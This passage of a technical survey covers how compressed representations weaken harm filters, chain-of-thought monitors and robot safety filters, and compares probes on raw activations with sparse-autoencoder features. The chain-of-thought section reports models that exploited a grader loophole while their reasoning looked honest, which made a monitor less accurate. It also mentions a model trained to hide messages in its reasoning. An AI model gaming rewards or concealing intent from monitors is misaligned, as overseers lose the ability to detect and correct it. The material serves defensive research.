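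This shortcut requires the states of all tokens. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct texts of up to 512 tokens from the last-token state alone. The decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, hardly more than the 4.7% it recovered from an untrained network. When Badger trained a transformer encoder and decoder together to reproduce their input, they recovered 95% of the tokens in texts of 256 tokens, so the size of the state was not the obstacle at that length.

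Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is never the reason a probe fails. Badger concludes that hidden states typically contain little information about the input. The two claims are compatible because Badger counts only the information a decoder can learn to extract with a fixed amount of computation, about a day on one modern graphics processor. A filter that has milliseconds to answer is much closer to Badger's setting. However, a filter does not have to recover the words, and a state from which a decoder recovers only 5% of the tokens may still clearly reveal harmful intent.

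### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure of what a limited classifier can extract. Let 𝒱 be the family of classifiers under consideration, for example all linear ones. Each classifier f receives a representation z and returns a probability for each label. Its cost on an item is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one quarter costs 2. The remaining uncertainty for the family is the lowest average cost that any member can reach:

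H_𝒱(Y|Z) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log₂ f[z](y).

H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity for classifiers that receive no input. The usable information is the difference,

I_𝒱(Z → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|Z).

If the family 𝒱 contains every possible classifier, usable information equals the ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that members of the family can ignore their input, so usable information is never negative.

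Suppose a representation consists of two yes/no features, all four combinations are equally likely, and an item is harmful if exactly one feature is present. The features determine the label, so the mutual information between them and the label is 1 bit. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Any nonzero weight on a feature moves the estimate in the same direction for one harmful combination and one harmless one, so the best choice is to set both weights to zero and give every item a probability of one half. The usable information for logistic regression is therefore 0 bits.

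Adding a third number, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, lets logistic regression get arbitrarily close to certainty, because the sum (feature 1) + (feature 2) − 2 × (third number) is 1 for every harmful item and 0 for every harmless one. The usable information is then 1 bit. The third number adds no mutual information, since it depends only on the other two. A representation can therefore contain all the information about a label even when a simple classifier can use none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) attributes this to encoding the label in a highly nonlinear form.

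Processing can increase usable information, even though the data processing inequality means it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted text, which carries the same mutual information about any label as its plain version, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. An ordinary language classifier, however, can use only the plain version. They argue that neural networks do something similar to decryption when they turn pixels or words into features. Harmful intent seems to be such a feature. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that it lay along a stable linear direction in the activations of 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to find it. In the same study, a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false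 positive rate of 1%.

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, which is very hard to estimate for thousands of activations. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of usable information from N examples typically shrinks as 1/√N. A richer family of classifiers needs more examples for an equally accurate estimate. Each estimate applies only to the family it was made with, so a low value for linear classifiers does not rule out a high value for a larger network.

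A family can do better than guessing even when the usable information is zero. In the example with two features, a linear rule that flags every item with at least one feature is right on three of the four combinations. Logistic regression still gains nothing, because its loss heavily penalises a confident error on the fourth.

Limited computing time can leave a classifier far short of what the information in its input would allow. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to separate some harmful prompts from harmless ones.

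### When a lossy step improves the filter

Limited training data separates a real classifier from the ideal one even if its design is right. Turgeman and Tirer study this case with two equally common classes whose items scatter around two averages in d dimensions, with the same normally distributed noise in every direction. Their classifier estimates the two averages from N labelled examples each and assigns a new item to the nearer one. With unlimited data it becomes the ideal classifier. They write S for the squared distance from either average to the midpoint, in units of the noise variance, and derive the approximate error rate

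Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

The number of dimensions d appears only in terms divided by N, so it matters only when data are scarce. Each extra dimension adds a coordinate to the averages the classifier has to estimate, and each estimate adds noise. Turgeman and Tirer prove that projecting the data to fewer dimensions, while keeping the direction that separates the classes, lowers the approximate error for every finite number of examples, although it does not improve the ideal classifier.

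The formula also applies when the projection loses some safety information. In the table below, the class averages are 3 standard deviations apart. One projection keeps 1,000 of 2,000 dimensions and the full distance between the averages. The other keeps 100 dimensions and 80% of the distance.

| Labelled examples per class | Error with all 2,000 dimensions | Error with 1,000 dimensions, full distance | Error with 100 dimensions, 80% of the distance |
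|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |

The projection that loses information gives by far the best filter with 100 examples per class, but the worst of the three with 1,000. More data barely helps beyond that point because its error is already close to its Bayes error of 11.5%. A team that tests an embedding-based filter on a small labelled set could therefore choose the embedding for good reasons and later find that more labels no longer improve the filter.

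Turgeman and Tirer show that one can learn a suitable projection from unlabelled data. This works because the noise in their model is equal in all directions, so the data vary most along the line between the two class averages. In the previous section's example, the noise in feature A was ten times as large as in feature B, and the direction of greatest variance was nearly useless for telling harmful items from harmless ones. So whether an encoder trained without labels keeps the safety information depends on whether harm accounts for much of the variation in its data.

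Turgeman and Tirer's image experiments fit the theory. They added noise to pictures from Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark for image classification, and trained an encoder on the unlabelled pictures to turn each one into 256 numbers. A small network on these numbers made fewer errors than a much larger network on the noisy pictures. As the number of labelled examples increased, this advantage grew and then shrank. Cleaning up the noisy pictures before classification also helped, but encoding helped more. They caution that tasks which need spatial detail, such as locating objects, may not benefit from encoding in the same way.

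In simulations with plentiful data, the relative gain was also larger when one class had fewer training examples than the other. This imbalance is usual for harmful content, although the test data were evenly split, unlike real traffic.

### Hiding a concept from linear classifiers

Researchers sometimes make information hard to use on purpose. In concept erasure, they change a representation so that classifiers can no longer predict some attribute from it, such as the gender of a person in a text, while disturbing the rest as little as possible. A moderation team might do this to stop a filter from treating groups of users differently. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), the method LEACE guarantees that after erasure no linear predictor does better than a constant guess when error is measured by a convex loss, such as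 the one used in logistic regression. It does this by making the average representation the same for items with and without the concept.

Equal averages leave a lot of information in place. In the example with two yes/no features, harmful and harmless items have the same average, one half for each feature, so the label is hidden from logistic regression in the sense that LEACE guarantees. A small nonlinear network could still recover it perfectly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that existing methods are generally vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers. Their method defends against such classifiers but makes the representation somewhat less useful for other tasks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods give only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

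The guarantee has gaps even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it holds for the sample used to fit the eraser, but not automatically for new data, and that equal group averages do not force the AUROC to 0.5. Suppose every harmful item scores 1, nine out of ten harmless items score 0, and the tenth scores 10. Both groups average 1, so logistic regression on this score gives it zero weight. Yet the score ranks a harmful item above a harmless one 90% of the time, and a threshold at 0.5 catches every harmful item and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

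In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call a representation log-linearly guarded against a concept if logistic linear classifiers can extract less than some small amount ε of usable information about it. They ask whether somebody could still infer the erased concept from the predictions of a linear classifier trained on the guarded representation for another task.

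Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the verdicts of a yes/no classifier also leak less than ε, at least for simplified classifiers that can output only two probability values. Any guess about the concept from a yes/no verdict must follow the verdict, reverse it or ignore it. Each of these is a linear rule on the representation, and the guarding already limits every linear rule. They prove a similar result for accuracy. If the concept is present in half of the data and no linear classifier predicts it with more than 52% accuracy, the rates at which a linear yes/no filter flags examples with and without the concept can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

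The guarantee fails for classifiers with several categories. With the two yes/no features, a four-way linear classifier can sort items into "neither", "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Anyone who sees the category can then recover the label by flagging the two middle categories. No single linear rule could pick out those two categories together, but choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when data is arranged in such regions, the classifier's outputs can reveal almost all of the concept, however well the representation is guarded.

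Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession and encoded with the language model BERT. After they erased gender, linear classifiers predicted it at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers that chose between two professions leaked little information about gender. But when the team trained classifiers specifically to leak, four to eight output categories were enough to recover gender completely. This shows that such classifiers exist, though the team does not conclude that every ordinary profession classifier leaks as much. The yes/no guarantee does not apply to a filter that sorts content into several categories, such as violence, fraud and self-harm.

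### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in the final output, such as a program that cheats on its tests, without seeing the output itself. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information the reasoning contains from the information a monitor extracts from it. In the paper's notation, X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property of the output that the monitor tries to detect.

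They compare an ideal monitor that has the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that has only the prompt. The gain in accuracy δ from the reasoning satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)),

with the information in nats, the unit that uses natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The reasoning can help only if it carries information about Y that the prompt lacks.

Suppose that half of all programs cheat, that the prompt gives no hint of which ones, and that the reasoning shifts the probability of cheating to either 60% or 40%. The ideal monitor's accuracy then rises from 50% to 60%. The reasoning carries 0.020 nats of information about cheating, for which the formula allows a gain of up to 20 points. Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how far probabilities can shift for a given amount of information, gives a tighter bound of √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), which is half as large and matches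 the 10-point gain in this example.

Reasoning that reveals a lot about the output need not reveal the property in question. The information that Z gives about the output splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The last term covers everything about the output that is irrelevant to Y. A chain of thought might describe a program's structure in detail but omit that the program hard-codes the answers to the tests.

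A real monitor is not ideal. Anwar and colleagues prove that its accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where ε is at most the sum of two errors:

- Information gap = average of KL(π(O|X,Z) ‖ q(O|X,Z)). Here π is the true probability of each output after this reasoning, and q is what the monitor expects.
- Elicitation error = average of KL(g(Y|X,O) ‖ v(Y|X,O)). Here g is the true probability that an output has the property, and v is the monitor's judgement of it.

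KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The information gap measures how badly the monitor misjudges what the reasoning will lead to. It can be large even if the reasoning contains everything needed, so despite its name it is not information loss in the sense of the previous sections. A monitor with a large elicitation error could predict the output correctly and still fail to recognise cheating, for instance because its instructions define cheating vaguely.

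A larger monitor or more time to think can reduce the elicitation error, while practice on the monitored model's own reasoning and outputs can reduce the information gap. The gap disappears by construction if the monitor uses the monitored model itself to predict the output. This may explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was its own best monitor. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

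The team also trained 7-billion-parameter models on tasks with loopholes. In one, the model solved hard maths problems for a grader that accepted any negative number as correct. Training did not reward the model for deceiving the monitor, but its reasoning came to look like an honest attempt while its answer exploited the loophole, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Adding a reward for passing the monitor's check lowered the monitor's accuracy further. When the team kept both rewards and added one for information shared between reasoning and output, the model never exploited the loophole on the maths problems. In another task, translating theorems into the formal language Lean, the shared-information reward substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

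Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal monitor with access to both would gain no further information about Y from the chain of thought. A real monitor may still benefit from reading it, because it may find a plan to cheat much easier to recognise in plain words than in a thousand lines of code. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out this practical advantage, which usable information measures.

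## Proofs and tests for safety filters in robots

Robots are easier to analyse than text, for which nobody knows the exact distributions that the bounds above require. Physical laws describe how a robot's state changes, and engineers can often measure safety as a number, such as the distance to the edge of a track. In simple systems, researchers can therefore calculate how much a lossy representation reduces safety.

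A robot's safety filter checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would lead to danger. Recent filters often receive the representation inside a world model instead of the physical state. A world model is a network that compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a short list of numbers and predicts how these numbers will change after each action.

### A failure that no monitor can detect

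Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, study a system with two variables:

ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂

ẋ₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

The dot means rate of change, u is the control input, and a, b and c are constants. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the representation is z = x₁, and a fiber consists of all states with the same x₁ and any value of x₂. The safety of a state is

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂,

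where ℓ is a positive constant, and the state is safe as long as h is at least zero.

Losing x₂ does not always matter. If a is positive and x₁ stays bounded, x₂ stays bounded too, and a cautious filter can allow for the worst case. If c is not zero, x₂ affects how x₁ moves, so a filter can compute x₂ as (ẋ₁ − u)/c, although a small c greatly amplifies measurement noise.

The dangerous case is a negative a with c = 0. Suppose a = −1, ℓ = 0.5, x₁ starts at 0 and there is no control input. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and the safety stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1·eᵗ, so the safety is 1 − 0.05·eᵗ, which turns negative after about three units of time and then falls without limit. In both cases x₁ stays at 0, so the filter receives the same data.

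Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function of the representation that never exceeds the true safety of any state the system can reach. Here a certificate's value at z = 0 would have to be lower than every safety value on the second trajectory, and no such number exists. The proof relies on the dropped variable growing by itself, being impossible to recover from the representation, and lowering safety without limit as it grows. The last property is essential because if safety depended on ℓ·tanh(x₂), which can never exceed ℓ, then 1 − z − ℓ would be a valid, though cautious, certificate.

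No monitor placed after the encoder can detect this failure either, even one that stores every past representation and control input, because these are identical on the safe and unsafe trajectories. Checking the world model's predictions does not help, because the model correctly predicts that x₁ changes at rate u and its error is always zero.

Prediction errors are useful to a safety filter when its model is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a filter that compares each predicted representation with the one computed from the next observation, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. They tested it in 480 runs on a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, it rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of three earlier filters. But in the two-variable system there would be no prediction error, so this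 filter would not become more cautious.

Ordinary training can produce an encoder that drops an unstable variable. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common method that trains the network to predict its next representation while keeping the representations spread out. The paper proves that this objective can reach its minimum even if the encoder has discarded every unstable direction, because the remaining directions can be perfectly predictable without them.

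Toso and colleagues also trained models on a simulated cartpole, a cart that must balance a pole. With the common recipe, a simple feedback controller failed in all ten trials. When they also trained the network to reconstruct the actions between two representations, the controller succeeded in all ten. However, two planners that search over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the common recipe. That representation apparently still held enough information for the task, but in a form the simple controller could not use.

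### How much safety a filter can still guarantee

When the dropped variable stays bounded, a filter can guarantee a minimum level of safety. The filter computes a score from the representation, called a barrier φ(z), and requires that φ fall no faster than α times its current value, where α is a constant the designer chooses. If the world model were exact, φ could approach zero but never cross it.

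The world model's error weakens this guarantee. Let γ be the largest difference between the representation's actual rate of change and the predicted one, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. The error can make φ fall faster than the rule allows, but by at most Lγ. Once φ reaches −Lγ/α, the rule requires it to rise at a rate of at least Lγ, which offsets the error, so φ never falls below that level. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this lower bound. It avoids the problem with fibers by requiring the barrier's safe region to contain only representations that no unsafe state shares. In the two-variable system, no representation meets that requirement because every fiber contains unsafe states.

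Mootz and colleagues instead put a number on the variation within a fiber. They choose one reference state on each fiber and require φ to be no higher than the true safety of that state. The fiber defect is the largest fall in safety from the reference state to any other reachable state on the same fiber, and D is its largest value over all fibers. If the system starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α, then at every later time

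h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

This minimum is below zero, so the bound alone does not guarantee safety. To guarantee safety, the designer has to subtract the margin Lγ/α + D from the barrier and then check that the controller can still satisfy the stricter condition.

The two-variable system shows the effect of D separately, because its model error is zero. Mootz and colleagues hold x₁ at 0.5, set b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, and start x₂ somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier is 1 − z. Over time x₂ approaches 0.5/a, which gives these values:

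| Decay rate a of the dropped variable | Barrier φ | Fiber defect D | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |

The barrier reads 0.5 in every row, although the system becomes unsafe once a falls below 0.5.

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show how to tell whether an encoder is adequate before training a filter. Under some technical conditions, a finite margin exists if safety does not depend on any hidden direction in which the state grows by itself. If safety does depend on such a direction, no continuous certificate exists. Engineers can check for this dependence with one standard matrix decomposition.

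### The cartpole experiment

Mootz and colleagues then estimated both margins for learned encoders on a simulated cartpole, whose state is the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track, so h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position.

An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed is useless for this purpose. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is. Two runs started with the pole in the same position but the cart in different positions. Their representations were identical throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

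For the main experiment, the team trained 60 small networks that compress the four state variables into two numbers. The plain version learned to predict how these numbers change and to imitate an expert controller. The other version added a safety-readout loss, which penalises the network if a linear formula cannot recover the cart's position from the two numbers. The team trained both versions with the same 30 random seeds and the same 40 runs of the expert.

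Both versions imitated the expert equally well. The readout loss reduced the typical error in the recovered position from 14 centimetres to 0.6. It also reduced the median estimate of the fiber defect from 0.80 to 0.03, or from 1.6 metres of cart travel to about 6 centimetres, with no overlap between the two versions. The world model's prediction errors did overlap, and were on average somewhat larger for the encoders with the readout loss (1.29 against 0.96), so an engineer who chose encoders by prediction error would have tended to pick the worse ones, trained without that loss.

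The team then compared the highest value the barrier can reach with the estimated margin it needs. If the margin is larger, the bound does not guarantee safety anywhere. The comparison excluded one plain encoder because its controller drove the cart off the track. At α = 4, the barrier could exceed the margin for none of the other 29 plain encoders and for 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout loss. A smaller α makes the model-error margin larger, and the count for encoders with the readout loss was 3 of 30 at α = 1 and 30 of 30 at α = 8. The count for plain encoders was zero at every setting.

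All 59 controllers in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the experiment measured what the bound could guarantee rather than how often carts crashed. Mootz and colleagues estimated the margins from samples, which can show that an encoder is inadequate but cannot certify one. Their encoders also received the true physical state, which a robot with a camera does not have.

### Failures on a real robot arm

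Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, it succeeded in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

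Kim and colleagues also estimated the safety information in each camera's images from the performance of a linear classifier, so their estimate measures usable information. The ordinary images removed 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, and the infrared images removed 80%. The classifier was 87% accurate with the ordinary images and 97% accurate with the infrared images, which made the ordinary camera look much better than it was.

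They then trained a world model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, even though the safety information in its representation was still only 15%. The training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan cools the wax, but not how hot the wax is. The filter therefore intervened too early and at widely varying temperatures.

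In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was empty or full of rice. Ordinary images show a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. The camera-only model estimated the risk of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues corrected the overconfidence with conformal calibration, which uses recorded failures to set the threshold so that the filter misses a new failure of the same kind with at most a chosen probability. Both filters then allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the harmless pours, but the camera-only filter allowed 18%. After calibration, the missing information led to unnecessary refusals rather than more missed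 spills.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "state aliasing" for representations that fail to distinguish situations in which the same action has different consequences. It gives three possible causes: the observation is insufficient, the model compresses away a critical feature, or the model fails to integrate past observations. The wax and rice failures are examples of insufficient observation, which a better encoder cannot fix.

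### Counting forced refusals

A later paper, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), measures the refusals that a representation forces on its filter. The method needs only logged actions labeled safe or hazardous. Two logged actions almost never have exactly the same representation, so the method groups similar representations and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous action.

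A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse every action in any cell that contains one, including the safe actions. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse. In the four-request example, encoder 1 has an overlap of one third, which is also the share of harmless requests that a filter had to flag, given the encoder's total variation distance.

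The team tested three designs in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block stands at a random place in the maze and appears only in the camera images. An action counted as a hazard if the ball hit a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The team calibrated every filter to accept at most 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

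| Representation the filter uses | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

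Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but nearly half of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder.

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the filter on the ordinary world model accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards involved walls, and a filter can use the ball's position and speed to avoid those. A low overall miss rate can therefore hide a much higher miss rate for a kind of harm that the representation barely records.

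The ordinary world model gave the two scenes of a pair slightly different representations, but the classifier could not use the difference. The median distance between the two representations was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between those of unrelated scenes. Differences between a language model's states can also be too small for a classifier to use, even though the map from inputs to states is injective.

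The overlap depends on the size of the cells. When the representations were divided into twice as many cells, the overlap fell to 37% for the separate encoder and about 85% for the ordinary world model. A trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a cell, which is why the filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little here, although the readout loss had worked well on the cartpole, possibly because the cartpole encoders had to preserve a continuous quantity, the cart's position, and the team gave that loss ten times the weight of the others. The maze model only had to predict a yes/no label, with a loss weight of one. The team trained each world model only once, so the comparison is not conclusive.

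### What carries over to text filters

A monitor cannot detect a variable hidden from it, whether or not the system is physical. An anomaly detector on an embedding, like the original classifier, cannot detect information the embedding has dropped. Overlap can also be measured for text, since this requires only labelled examples and a way to group similar representations.

The idea of readout training carries over. Developers can include the safety label in an encoder's training instead of hoping that a general-purpose encoder keeps the information needed to predict it. The maze results suggest that a separate safety encoder may work better than adding a safety loss to a shared one.

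The transfer bound does not carry over directly to conversations. No equation describes how a conversation will develop, so nothing corresponds to the decay rate a, which keeps a hidden variable within limits. Text also lacks a measurable safety function like the cart's distance from the edge. With only a yes/no label, the fiber defect is 1 if even one fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe case, so it cannot rank encoders, as Mootz and colleagues point out. Conformal calibration assumes that new hazards come from the same source as the recorded ones, an assumption an attacker can easily violate.

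Without a safety function, one option is to score the results of each possible decision. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) does this for controllers that choose whether a language model should help with a request, ask for more information or refuse. Li and Shen call a representation decision-sufficient if the best controller that receives it does as well, on average, as the best one that receives the full situation. This requires less than statistical sufficiency, because the representation may discard anything that does not change the outcome.

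Their audit divides a controller's excess loss into three parts. The information gap is the loss that remains even with the best possible rule for the representation the controller receives. The accessibility gap comes from restricting the controller to a simpler family of rules, and the fitting gap comes from imperfect training within that family. In a test on the language model Qwen2.5, the controller received 16 on/off features from a sparse autoencoder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information, accessibility and fitting gaps were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022, so nearly half of the excess loss would have remained even with the best possible rule for those features.

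Two human raters scored the responses of another model, SmolLM2, whose controller received only two such features and the text of the policy in force. On 96 situations from policy areas that Li and Shen had not used for fitting, the information gap was 0.117 with one autoencoder and 0.108 with another. In one case, the controller received the same input for requests for an accessible meeting and for fabricated documents. Helping with the meeting had a loss of 0, and refusing the fabrication had a loss of 0.1. A controller that has to treat both requests alike does best by refusing both, which raises the average loss from 0.05 to 0.31.

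Checking situations in pairs can miss conflicts that appear only among three or more. Li and Shen construct three situations in which any two share an acceptable response, but no response is acceptable in all three. They found no natural example that held up on retesting.

Two on/off features can in principle encode three choices, so the gaps depend on which features the controller received as well as how few. The gap shrank as Li and Shen added features, and often vanished. But with many features, each situation can have its own code, and the best rule then memorises the scores. A zero gap on such a table is no evidence that the controller would handle new requests.

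## Experiments that compress a representation and measure detection

Li and Shen audited controllers that received a few features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the language model's full activations. To measure how much such compression weakens a harm detector, researchers train one classifier on the original representation and another of the same type on the compressed version, then test both on the same items. If the classifier on the compressed version does worse, the compression has made some information unusable to that type of classifier, though another type might still extract it.

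### Probes before and after a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the standard form, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses with 16,384 features, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature and sets negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the features with a second set of weights. If a is the list of activations, z the list of feature values and â the reconstruction, training minimises

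‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction. The sum pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. Neither term depends on whether the text is harmful.

Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than there are activations, so they lose information because only a few features are active at once. One published autoencoder for Google's model Gemma 2 9B has about 114 active features per token, while the model has 3,584 activations per token. The features therefore record about 114 weighted sums of the activations. Two states get the same code if they activate the same features and differ only in ways that don't change these sums.

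In 2025 Smith and colleagues measured the effect on harm detection in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes on 4,046 prompts, taking harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text designed to make a model ignore its safety training) to some harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that the probes had not seen.

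A probe on the raw activations of layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary held-out prompts and 0.999 out of distribution. The team then trained the same kind of probe on the reconstruction â. It did worse by these amounts:

| Autoencoder | Loss of AUROC on training prompts | On ordinary held-out prompts | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Same, with further training on chat conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

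The loss was 16 to 27 times as large on the unfamiliar prompts. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would probably have ignored the loss. If half of the 1,014 held-out prompts were harmful, one harmful prompt scoring below every harmless one would lower the AUROC by 0.002.

Ordinary tests hide the loss because familiar harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in several ways, and a probe can tell them apart using only one. Suppose two independent cues, the wording of a request and its purpose, each separate the classes by 4 standard deviations in the training data. A probe that adds the two cues has an AUROC of 0.99997. If an autoencoder discards the purpose, a probe on the wording alone still reaches 0.998, a loss of only 0.002. Now suppose that in new data the wording separates the classes by only 2.4 standard deviations, while the purpose still separates them by 4. The probe with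 both cues still reaches 0.999, but the probe on the wording falls to 0.955, a loss of 0.044. These numbers are made up, but the losses are close to the ones Smith and colleagues measured.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on small numbers of features. A probe on the single best feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on ordinary held-out prompts but clearly worse than the raw probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

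They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may also have missed some concepts or learned them badly, or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. The probe on the reconstruction did worse even though the decoder is linear, which lets the probe draw on every feature at once. This suggests that the autoencoder missed something.

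The comparison may understate the value of features in one respect. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, which the team noticed because a feature for question marks separated the classes very well. They corrected such differences before the final comparison, which helped the raw probe too.

### More tasks and more models

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 yes/no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

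To avoid choosing winners with hindsight, the team simulated an engineer who tries several methods and keeps the one that scores best on validation data. They checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the engineer's options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The probes did not help on average when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples or reduced one class to 5% of the data. They also did not beat logistic regression on raw activations when the team flipped up to half of the training labels. Safety teams often have few labels and rare positives, so these conditions are closer to theirs than the balanced case.

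On eight tasks with altered test data, probes on autoencoder features often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single autoencoder feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but the AUROC dropped to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. A classifier that relies on this feature would miss the French phrase even if the raw activations represent it clearly.

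Probes did better with autoencoders that kept more features active at once, while the total number of features mattered little. This fits the idea that sparsity causes the loss.

Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* compares the two kinds of probe on jailbreak detection, using a benchmark called SAEGuardBench with six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC with raw activations | AUROC with autoencoder features |
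|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

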